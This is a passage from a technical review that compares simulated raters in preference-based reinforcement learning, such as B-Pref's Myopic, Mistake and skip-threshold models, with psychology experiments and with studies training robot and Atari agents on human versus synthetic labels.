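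Participants systematically preferred sequences that grew, and a considerable proportion chose them even when the shrinking sequence was worth more. They were playing for real money, so choosing the less valuable sequence cost them money.

Vestergaard and Schultz explain the choices with a leaky integrator, a running total that loses a fixed fraction of its value as each new coin arrives. Each coin's weight therefore falls exponentially with age, as a reward's weight does under B-Pref's recency discount. People whose totals leaked more slowly chose the poorer sequence less often. The experiment gives some support to smooth exponential weighting, but it doesn't rule out the peak-end rule, because a growing sequence ends at its peak.

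Their model bases the probability of a choice on the ratio of the two totals, while B-Pref's uses the difference. Doubling the value of every coin therefore doesn't change the probabilities in their model.

### Displays as short as a robot clip

Bronfman, Brezis and Usher (2016), in *Non-monotonic Temporal-Weighting Indicates a Dynamically Modulated Evidence-Integration Mechanism*, used displays about as long as the clips in preference learning. Thirteen people watched two flickering discs for one, two or three seconds and chose the one that had been brighter overall. The discs' brightness changed every tenth of a second. In some trials, the researchers altered the difference in brightness during one fifth of the display and measured how much this changed accuracy.

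In one- and two-second displays, people gave extra weight to the beginning, the opposite of B-Pref's assumption. In three-second displays, the first and last fifths counted for more than the second fifth. Nine of the 13 people showed this pattern individually, and in two further experiments with ten people each, the weight also dipped between the start and the end.

Comparing this with γ = 0.9 requires converting steps into seconds. *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024), which tries to ask people easier queries, showed them 50-step clips of simulated robots, each lasting 1.5 seconds. At that speed, the last seven steps, which carry half of the Myopic rater's weight, take only a fifth of a second.

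People use much more of a display than that. Bronfman and colleagues' participants chose correctly 72.9% of the time after one second and 79.6% after three. If the flicker were the only source of error, a viewer with the Myopic rater's weights would have improved from 72.9% to only about 73.5%, because by the end they would have almost forgotten the first two seconds. A viewer who weighted every moment equally would have reached about 85% (original calculation). The participants' accuracy fell between the two, well above the Myopic rater's.

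Comparing brightness is much simpler than judging how a robot walks, and how much weight people give each part of a sequence can depend on the task. In *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence*, people gave more weight to the first part of a sequence and less to the second when they had to make a choice halfway through. This happened with visual displays (10 people) and with numbers (20 people). A rater who makes up their mind midway through a clip might shift weight in the same way.

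For clips of an agent, the closest measurement comes from the delivery game, where Knox and colleagues fitted separate weights to the rewards in a clip, the prospects in its final state and the prospects in its starting state. If the rewards have a weight of 1, the final state has a weight of 0.94 and the starting state −0.53. The end of a clip therefore mattered a great deal, but the subjects also remembered the beginning, since they gave less credit to a clip that started from a good position. The clips had only three steps, so the subjects would have had little trouble remembering them.

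*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* raises a different objection, that an earlier event can change the value of a later one. In one of its simulated tasks, reaching the treasure earns nothing unless the agent has already collected a key. No set of weights on separate steps can represent this dependence, whether the weights favour early or late steps.

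A recency discount is therefore a reasonable guess for sequences that last several seconds. For clips of one or two seconds, these experiments don't support a discount as steep as 0.9 per step, and the brightness study is evidence against one.

### Three reasons to decline a query

A person might decline to choose between two clips because both are bad, because they look too alike, or because each is better in a different respect. For the walking robot, the clips might show two robots lying on the floor, two walking equally well, or a fast one that stoops and a slow one that stands upright. B-Pref's skip threshold models only the case where both clips are bad.

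A simulated rater can use the gap in return to detect, approximately, when two clips are too alike to compare. It can't tell from the returns when each clip is better in a different respect, such as when one robot is faster and the other has better posture. The reward function weighs speed against posture at a fixed rate, so the faster robot's return may be far higher, far lower or the same, but a human viewer may not have decided how to weigh the two. To simulate this kind of skip, the program would need separate measures of speed and posture.

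Most of the evidence from people is about similar clips. Mu, Luan and colleagues labelled clips themselves, answering 60 queries at each of several differences in return between the clips. Their answers matched the true reward less often as the difference shrank, so they designed a simulated rater that answers at random when two returns are close and correctly otherwise.

Their rater compares the returns of the full episodes that the clips come from, on the grounds that people judge a policy by its overall performance. This is odd because a person sees only the clips. When the two episodes earned similar returns, the rater may answer at random even if one clip shows a stride and the other a fall.

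Mu, Luan and colleagues also show why choosing queries by disagreement between reward models, as PEBBLE does, produces many pairs with similar returns. If each model estimates the returns with independent, normally distributed errors, the predicted preferences vary most when the true returns are nearly equal. This usual way of choosing informative queries therefore favours the ones that people find hardest.

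### CLARIFY's simulated rater

Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CLARIFY*, carried this work over to offline learning, where the agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour. Their simulated rater skips a query when

$$\big|G(\sigma^1) - G(\sigma^2)\big| < \kappa\, H\, \bar r$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward per step in the collection and H is the number of steps in a segment. They call κ the "skip rate", but it sets the size of the threshold and not the share of queries that the rater skips.

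This is nearly the same test that B-Pref's Equal rater uses for ties, but CLARIFY's rater discards the query instead of returning a tie. Its threshold stays fixed because the recorded behaviour doesn't change. The threshold is also much higher, with κ set to 0.5 or 0.7, compared with 0.1 in B-Pref. For example, if an average 50-step walking clip earns 30, the thresholds are 15 and 21. With κ = 0.5, the rater would discard a query comparing returns of 26 and 40.

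With κ = 0.5, the rater answered 36% to 50% of the queries from a standard reward-learning method on four tasks, but only 13% to 32% of those from OPRL, which selects queries by disagreement. The analysis of close pairs would predict this lower rate.

CLARIFY learns from skipped queries as well as answered ones. It trains a network to represent each clip as a point in space, moving the two clips of an answered query apart and the two clips of a skipped query together. It then looks for new pairs at distances where the rater has usually answered. This raised the share of answered queries to between 47% and 76%.

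Each result in the table is the average of six training runs. Results are success rates in percent for the first seven tasks, which use a robot arm, and returns for the last two. The "true reward" column shows agents that learned from the task's own reward on the same recorded behaviour. In the other columns, the first number is for κ = 0.5 and the second for κ = 0.7.

| Task | True reward | Standard method | OPRL | CLARIFY |
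|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a box | 95 | 0.3 / 0.2 | 8 / 7 | 29 / 18 |
| Turn a dial | 77 | 14 / 17 | 57 / 63 | 78 / 79 |
| Open a drawer | 99 | 50 / 46 | 73 / 47 | 84 / 79 |
| Pull a handle | 99 | 80 / 75 | 84 / 84 | 95 / 95 |
| Hammer | 72 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 15 / 5 | 27 / 29 |
| Insert a peg | 88 | 9 / 5 | 22 / 24 | 24 / 23 |
| Sweep into a hole | 79 | 23 / 17 | 61 / 52 | 68 / 60 |
| HalfCheetah | 607 | 205 / 235 | 532 / 514 | 617 / 593 |
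| Walker | 830 | 323 / 306 | 646 / 664 | 796 / 817 |

CLARIFY had the highest average of the six preference-based methods on all nine tasks at κ = 0.5 and on eight at κ = 0.7. On some tasks, such as inserting a peg, its lead was much smaller than the variation between runs. Raising κ from 0.5 to 0.7 usually made little difference to the three methods in the table, although OPRL's success at opening a drawer fell from 73% to 47%.

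These results don't show how much skipping itself lowers performance, because the comparison has no preference-based runs without skipping. The rater was certainly demanding. For several tasks, Mu, Hu and colleagues used higher-quality recorded behaviour than an earlier study had, so that the methods wouldn't all fail. The standard method's figures are also somewhat uncertain, because the paper gives it 23% on the sweeping task at κ = 0.5 but 61% in a separate comparison with the same 1,000 queries. That comparison may have mislabelled OPRL as the standard method, since 61% is exactly OPRL's result.

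### How often people answer, and how often they are right

Mu, Hu and colleagues checked their simulated rater by labelling pairs of clips with set differences in return. The differences were 10, 100 and 300 for the dial and hammer tasks, and 1, 10 and 30 for Walker. The labellers watched 1.5-second clips, answered 20 queries at each difference across three random seeds, and skipped any query that seemed unclear. Both the share of clear answers and their accuracy rose with the difference in return. The paper shows these results only as a plot.

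The trend supports a rater that skips similar clips, but it is also evidence against B-Pref's Stoc rater on arm tasks. With β = 1 and a difference of 10, Stoc picks the worse clip about once in 22,000 queries. The labellers were noticeably less accurate at that difference than at larger ones, so they must have picked the worse clip far more often than Stoc does.

Mu, Hu and colleagues then trained Walker agents on their own labels. Each method had three runs with 100 queries each.

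| | CLARIFY | OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Queries with a clear answer | 63% | 53% |
| Clear answers that matched the true reward | 87% | 67% |
| Agent's average return | 421 | 266 |

The labellers declined 37% of CLARIFY's queries and 47% of OPRL's, even though they knew the task well. Of the queries they did answer, they got 13% wrong for CLARIFY and 33% wrong for OPRL. CLARIFY's simulated rater also skips queries, but it makes no mistakes on the ones it answers.

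The study is small, and the labellers had designed one of the two methods they were comparing. Their written instructions also made them unlikely to skip a pair because each clip was better in a different respect. For Walker, they were to judge stability first, then speed or smoothness, and then upright posture, so a labeller who followed this order never had to trade speed against posture. An ordinary viewer without such a ranking might skip these pairs more often.

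### Ties and the just-noticeable difference

In psychology, a just-noticeable difference is the smallest difference that a person can reliably detect. B-Pref's tie threshold is a crude version of this idea, because its simulated rater measures both returns perfectly. In a more realistic model, the rater perceives the gap between the returns with some error and declines to choose if the perceived gap is too small.

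Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model in this way in 1967. If Δ is the first segment's lead in return, the probabilities of the two possible choices are

$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\eta - \beta\Delta}}, \qquad P(\text{second}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\eta + \beta\Delta}}$$

and the remaining probability goes to "tie". The number η sets how large the perceived gap must be before the rater chooses. If η = 0, ties disappear and the formula becomes the ordinary softmax.

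The next table shows what the model predicts for η = 1.1, treating every unclear query as a tie (original calculation).

| βΔ | Queries answered | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 68% |
| 1.3 | 63% | 87% |
| 3 | 89% | 98% |
| 5 | 98% | 99.8% |

Both columns rise smoothly with the gap, as they did in the labelling experiment. Two of the rows are close to the results of the Walker training runs. Labellers answered 53% of OPRL's queries and got 67% of those right, which fits a βΔ of 0.47 and an η of 1.06. CLARIFY's queries fit a βΔ of 1.31 and an η of 1.11. The labellers' threshold thus appears about the same for both methods, while the typical gap was almost three times as large for CLARIFY's queries.

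This is only weak support for the model. Adjusting two numbers is enough to match any two measured percentages of this kind, so the only test is whether the values of η are similar, and their similarity could be a coincidence. The calculation also uses a single gap for each set of queries, although each set contained many different gaps. Even so, the model accounts for declined queries and wrong answers together, whereas B-Pref uses separate settings for them.

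### Slips on easy queries

B-Pref's Mistake rater answers one query in ten wrongly, no matter how obvious the right answer is. Knox and colleagues point out that Christiano and colleagues, who also assumed a constant error rate, didn't explain how they chose it.

They tested the idea on their delivery-game data by adding a constant chance of a random answer to each preference rule (summed reward and regret) and fitting that chance to people's choices. This didn't improve either rule's predictions.

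This isn't strong evidence that people never make mistakes, because Knox and colleagues had already removed everyone who ever preferred hitting a sheep. That filter excluded 35 (41%) of the 85 people who had passed the comprehension test.

The 41% is a share of people, not of answers, so the error rate it implies depends on how many such pairs each person saw. A slip rate of 10% per pair would exclude about 41% of people if everyone saw five pairs, and a rate of 2.6% would exclude the same share if everyone saw 20 (original calculation). Some of the 35 may also have repeated an error because they misunderstood the game, which would make the rate of accidental slips lower still.

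Misunderstanding was common among these online workers. Of the 143 who took part, 58 failed the comprehension test, although the study admitted only workers with an approval rating of at least 99%. Among the 61 volunteers who came to Vestergaard and Schultz's laboratory, only one seemed not to engage with the task. An error rate measured in one group may therefore not apply to another.

People can answer almost perfectly when the question is easy and they understand it, as the seven people in Ghosal and colleagues' study did. Labellers made errors on 13% of CLARIFY's queries, but that figure includes mistakes on difficult pairs, so their rate of accidental errors on obvious pairs was probably well below 10%.

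### Disagreement is not the same as error

When nobody knows the true reward, researchers often measure how often raters agree rather than how often they err. People who compare language models' answers typically agree on about 65% of queries. If every query had one right answer and people erred independently, that level of agreement would mean each person was right about 77% of the time. Two Mistake raters with ε = 0.1 would agree 82% of the time.

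But the same 65% could arise without any errors. Suppose 77% of people prefer short answers, the rest prefer long ones, and everyone always follows their taste. Two random people would then agree on 65% of the queries that offer a short answer and a long one. Asking the same person twice would distinguish the explanations, because a person with a fixed taste would always repeat their answer, while a person who errs at random would contradict themselves on 35% of queries. The protocols of *S-EPOA* and *CLARIFY* don't include repeated queries. They also don't relate accuracy to response time, which might have shown whether people err when they rush or when the choice is hard.

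Agreement also depends on which queries people see. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark of language-model agents, had two people independently choose the better of two trajectories. The researchers had first used language models to score the trajectories, discarded cases that remained ambiguous, and paired strong trajectories with lower-ranked ones. Two people would probably agree less often on unfiltered pairs.

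Even when an answer disagrees with a known reward, the labeller hasn't always made a mistake. CLARIFY's labellers were told to put stability before speed, whereas the task's reward combines several measures into one number. A labeller who followed the instructions perfectly could therefore give some answers that the paper counts as wrong.

The Mistake rater answers every query, so a fair comparison with ε = 0.1 must include the queries that people declined. If CLARIFY's labellers had guessed on those, they would have answered about 27% of CLARIFY's queries and 41% of OPRL's incorrectly (original calculation). An ε of 0.1 is therefore too low for the difficult queries that learners tend to select and probably too high for obvious ones.

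## Human and simulated labels compared on the same tasks

The psychology experiments and small labelling studies mostly isolate one rater habit at a time. Other researchers have trained the same algorithm on the same task twice, once with labels from people and once with labels from a program, and compared the resulting agents. This tests the whole simulated rater at once, including the effect of leaving out habits that nobody thought to simulate. But when the two agents differ, it is often hard to tell why.

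### The first large comparison

Christiano and colleagues compared human and simulated labels in 2017 on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. On each robot task, people answered 700 queries, while a perfect simulated rater answered 350, 700 or 1,400. The results with simulated labels are averages over five runs per robot task and three per Atari game, but each task had only one run with human labels, so luck may explain some of the differences. One of the researchers labelled two of the robot tasks because time was short, and contractors labelled the rest.

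On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as perfect ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where human labels worked significantly better. The instructions for Ant told contractors to look first for a robot that was standing upright. The task's reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but this bonus was apparently less useful to the learner.

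On most Atari games, 5,500 human labels worked about as well as the same number of perfect simulated labels, or slightly worse. They often worked about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest the shortfall may have arisen because contractors made mistakes, because different contractors labeling the same run were inconsistent with each other, or because their uneven working rates concentrated the labels in narrow parts of the game.

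Two games didn't fit this pattern. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom discovers what earns points. Contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their labels beat one trained on the game's real score. In Q\*bert, where a character hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. The researchers suspect that short clips of this game are confusing.

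Random flips could account for the usual shortfall. When preferences are nearly even, 5,500 labels with a flip probability of 0.11 are about as informative as 3,300 perfect ones, and a flip probability of 0.15 makes labels about half as informative as perfect ones (original calculation). B-Pref's ε of 0.1 is close to the 0.11 figure. But flips can only remove information, so they can't explain why people did better than the perfect rater on Ant and Enduro.

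### When people try to help the agent

Ibarz and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine Atari games with an agent that also learned from an expert's demonstrations. Contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning gave 3,400 or 6,800 labels per game. Their labels worked better than the perfect rater's only on Beamrider, a shooting game. They worked clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and about as well on most of the others.

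The human advantage on Enduro had disappeared in this experiment, which used a different reinforcement learning algorithm. The agents played better than the human expert in every condition. Hints from people presumably help an agent less when it can find the points by itself.

Ibarz and colleagues list four reasons why an agent trained on human labels might score badly: the reward model doesn't fit the labels, the agent fails to maximise the learned reward, people make labelling errors, or people want something other than a high score. Only the first two can occur with a perfect rater. The perfect rater's labels usually produced a reward model that tracked the score well, so the researchers could look for the cause of poor scores in the human labels.

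In Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare, people marked clips down when the character died, although dying doesn't reduce the score. This game was also very sensitive to labelling errors. The annotator also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. A similar preference had helped on Enduro, but in Montezuma's Revenge it created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

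A likely explanation is that people were judging progress, while the learning algorithm treated their preferences as comparisons of total reward. If people prefer clips of a character approaching a door, the reward model may assign a reward to approaching it. The agent can then collect that reward repeatedly by walking to the door and back, unless the model also assigns an equal penalty to walking away.

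Some differences were harmless. Over clips of 25 steps, the reward model trained on human labels for Q\*bert didn't distinguish covering one tile from covering two, but the model trained on perfect labels did. Over 1,000 steps, both models tracked the score well.

### Fifty people per query

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger study with 2,033 crowd workers from 46 countries. The tasks were to teach a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk or run. In each of ten rounds, 50 workers judged each of 200 pairs of clips per task, and the majority answer became the label. The learner, a variant of PEBBLE, used 100 labels per round, and the researchers drew ten different random samples of the human labels to get ten runs.

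The table gives the agent's return as a fraction of the return of an agent trained on the true reward. The first two rows come from a separate test in which both raters labelled the same clips from the first round. The other rows come from full training runs, where each agent's behaviour determined which clips its rater saw next.

| Stage | Rater | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one round of labels | People | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
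| | Perfect rater | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Up to the last round | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Perfect rater | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last round | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Perfect rater | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

After one round, people's labels gave better results than the perfect rater's on all three tasks, even though their majority answer matched the perfect rater's on only 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the advantage to ties, which only the people declared. This fits the B-Pref experiments in which the Equal rater led to better results than Oracle.

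Most of the mismatches must come from ties and from judgements that many people shared. Independent errors can't explain much of the mismatch, because a majority vote of 50 people would be right about 90% of the time even if each person picked the better clip only 60% of the time (original calculation).

The human labels fell behind only after the last round. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people can't guide the agent as well once its behaviour is close to the target, but their other measurements don't clearly support this. Agreement between workers rose during training, from about 0.1 to 0.45 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. For standing, which had the largest final gap, agreement between the crowd and the perfect rater rose slightly towards the end.

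Labelling stopped after 190,000 steps but training continued to 500,000, which suggests another explanation. Ibarz and colleagues found that a new agent trained on a frozen reward model sometimes learned to exploit flaws that new labels would have corrected. The crowd's reward models may have had more of these flaws, and the agents had another 310,000 steps to find them. Collecting labels until the end of training would test this.

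High agreement didn't make labels more useful either. Compared with training on a random selection, training on only the 100 pairs with the most agreement lowered the score after one round from 0.66 to 0.55 for standing and from 0.87 to 0.56 for walking, but raised it slightly for running. A dataset of confident, unanimous answers probably leaves out many close pairs, which show the learner when two behaviours are about equally good.

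### Whether the same methods win

A benchmark can still be useful when its scores are too high or too low, as long as it ranks the methods correctly. Metcalf and colleagues tested only one method, so their study can't show whether the ranking is correct.

*Preference Transformer* compares three reward models. The standard model scores each step separately. The second, a recurrent network, takes earlier steps into account, and the third, a transformer, also learns how much weight to give each step. The paper's researchers labelled 100 to 1,000 pairs of three-second clips per task. The agents learned from recorded behaviour, with eight runs per condition. The table shows average scores. For mazes and locomotion, 100 is expert performance, and the arm scores are success rates in percent.

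| Tasks | Rater | Standard | Recurrent | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | Perfect rater | 26 | 39 | 50 |
| | People | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Locomotion | Perfect rater | 80 | 86 | 80 |
| | People | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Robot arm | Perfect rater | 77 | 73 | 78 |
| | People | 73 | 69 | 75 |

On the mazes and the arm, the reward models rank in the same order with human labels as with perfect simulated ones. On locomotion, the recurrent model comes first with perfect labels and the transformer comes first with human ones. This difference depends on one of the four locomotion datasets, which had only 100 labels. Without that dataset, the transformer comes first and the standard model last with both kinds of label (original calculation). A bigger problem for simulation is the size of the transformer's lead over the standard model on locomotion, which was 0.5 points with perfect labels and 21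 points with human ones.

*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar pair of reward models with about 100 paid workers who had no background in reinforcement learning or robotics. The workers saw five examples labelled by experts, and the researchers discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold on expert-labelled checks. In a driving task, these steps raised agreement with the experts to 98%, so the labels are cleaner than an ordinary crowd's.

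The next table shows average scores on nine locomotion datasets, over three runs, for three algorithms that learn from recorded behaviour.

| Algorithm | Perfect rater, standard | Perfect rater, transformer | People, standard | People, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 73.7 | 69.9 | 73.3 | 69.1 |
| CQL | 50.9 | 52.1 | 50.1 | 55.7 |
| TD3BC | 74.8 | 63.3 | 51.9 | 71.8 |

With TD3BC, the choice of rater changes which reward model looks better. It also changes the ranking of the algorithms. With the standard reward model, TD3BC scores slightly higher than IQL on perfect labels but 21 points lower on human labels.

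Yuan and colleagues also tested the three algorithms on mazes and robot-hand tasks, for a total of nine combinations of algorithm and task group. In four of them, the better reward model changes when human labels replace perfect ones, though of those four only TD3BC on locomotion has a wide margin with both kinds of label. In seven of the nine, the switch to human labels shifts the comparison in the transformer's favour (original calculation). The same happens in all three groups of tasks in *Preference Transformer*.

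This would be expected if people's answers depend on how the events in a clip fit together. A perfect rater's labels come from adding up separate rewards, which the standard model can represent exactly, so the transformer has little room to do better. However, the nine combinations are weaker evidence than nine independent experiments because they share labels and tasks.

Human labels led to higher scores than perfect simulated labels on all five Atari games that Yuan and colleagues tested, with 2,000 labelled pairs each. The differences on Boxing, Enduro and Pong were tiny. On Breakout, the average score was 33.5 with human labels and 3.0 with perfect ones. Ibarz and colleagues had earlier found human labels clearly worse on that game. Filtered labels and recorded behaviour may both have contributed to the different result.

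*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) found that Preference Transformer's reward model did much worse with simulated labels than with human ones when combined with CQL, but about equally well with both when combined with IQL. The paper's own method had the best average with both kinds of labels.

Other rankings of methods under simulated labels have held under human labels. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2025) proposes SDP, which starts training the reward model before anyone labels a clip. The learner collects behaviour from an agent that acts at random, and the reward model learns to give all of it the lowest possible reward. The agent then practises briefly so that the first clips the rater sees show new behaviour.

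With a simulated rater, adding SDP to four existing preference-based methods on nine tasks significantly improved performance in 23 of 36 cases and never significantly reduced it. The researchers then tested SDP with 16 people, 12 of whom worked or studied in artificial intelligence. Seven people labelled clips of a swinging pendulum, with 40 labels per method, and 12 labelled clips of a pole on a cart, with 48 labels per method; three people did both tasks. Each person trained one agent with PEBBLE and one with PEBBLE plus SDP. The agents trained with SDP again did significantly better on both tasks, in either final performance or performance over the whole run. Most of SDP's benefit comes before the first label, so its advantage probably depends less on how the rater chooses than the transformer's advantage does. CLARIFY also kept its lead over OPRL in a small test with human labels.

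In nearly all of these comparisons, the simulated rater follows the task's reward exactly. CLARIFY's rater is a partial exception because it skips close pairs. The comparisons therefore show how well Oracle predicts results with people, but not whether Stoc, Mistake or Myopic would predict them better. Researchers could test this by training several methods with each of B-Pref's simulated raters and with people, then checking which simulated rater produces a ranking of the methods closest to the ranking from human labels.

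### What the five settings can't reproduce

B-Pref's settings change how a simulated rater responds to the task's reward, but they don't add the other criteria that people often use. In *Preference Transformer*, the scripted rater preferred a maze clip because the robot was nearer the goal, while the human preferred the other clip because the robot in the first had overturned. Raising the probability of label flips can't imitate this, because those flips are random and a dislike of overturned robots is consistent.

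Instructions can also make human labels differ from simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues told contractors judging clips of a robot arm that has to reach a dot that being near the dot for part of the clip and far for the rest was worse than staying at an intermediate distance. They describe the robot rewards as linear in distance. Under a linear reward, a clip spent half at 0 cm and half at 10 cm ties with one spent entirely at 5 cm, but contractors following the instructions would prefer the second.

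Human preferences can be a better training goal than the benchmark's reward. In a left-turn driving task, Yuan and colleagues' agent succeeded 70% of the time with human labels, 52% with perfect labels and 53% when it trained directly on the reward, which the researchers had carefully built from eight terms. In one example, the agent trained on the reward hit the vehicle ahead, while the one trained on human labels stopped and waited. Human labels could produce the higher score here because the researchers measured success separately from the reward. When a benchmark scores agents by the reward itself, an agent may score lower for following people's wishes.

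An experimenter could simulate a difference in goals by using one reward to generate the labels and another to score the agent. For example, the rater's reward could include a large bonus for staying upright that the score leaves out. None of B-Pref's five settings does this, but it would be easy to add.

Human raters also have only the video to judge from. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty on joint forces for this reason, but the walking reward in *Preference Transformer* still includes an energy penalty, which raters can only guess at from the movement.

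*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found in a human study that people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affect their preferences, and that simple interventions can change those beliefs. For example, if a clip ends with a robot leaning forward, a viewer who thinks it can recover may prefer that clip, while one who expects it to fall may not. The paper's simulations also show that labellers often do better when they don't assume the agent will act optimally.

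These beliefs and the viewer's standards may change as the viewer watches the agent improve. In B-Pref, the Equal rater's tie threshold rises with the agent's return. On the standing task, Metcalf and colleagues' crowd instead declared fewer ties and stated more preferences as training went on. But the clips also changed, so those in later pairs may have been easier to tell apart. Showing people some early pairs again near the end would distinguish between the two explanations.

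Tiredness is even harder to assess. In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues describe evidence from surveys that people answer differently late in a long task, but they knew of no study that had measured this in labelling for reinforcement learning. They also list distraction, misunderstanding and settling for quick answers. Delays can affect learning even when every answer is correct. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, progress on a one-legged hopping robot was irregular because one contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule.

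### The practical case for simulation

Metcalf and colleagues collected about 280,000 answers from workers to test one method on three tasks. At the three to five seconds per query that Christiano and colleagues measured, those answers would take between 230 and 390 hours. A simulated rater avoids this work, and its answers follow a known rule, which let Ibarz and colleagues trace some failures to the human labels.

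Kaufmann and colleagues want simulated labels to remain a core part of evaluation, alongside human ones. Metcalf and colleagues consider them good enough for developing methods and testing their components, but warn that conclusions about final performance may not carry over to people. The results for reward models also suggest that labels from a perfect simulated rater are a poor test of any component meant to represent human judgement more accurately.

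Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested their methods on people other than the authors. The time such tests take doesn't fully explain why the rest had not, since Muslimani and Taylor's own test of two methods on two simple tasks took 19 sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, or at most 29 hours of participants' time.
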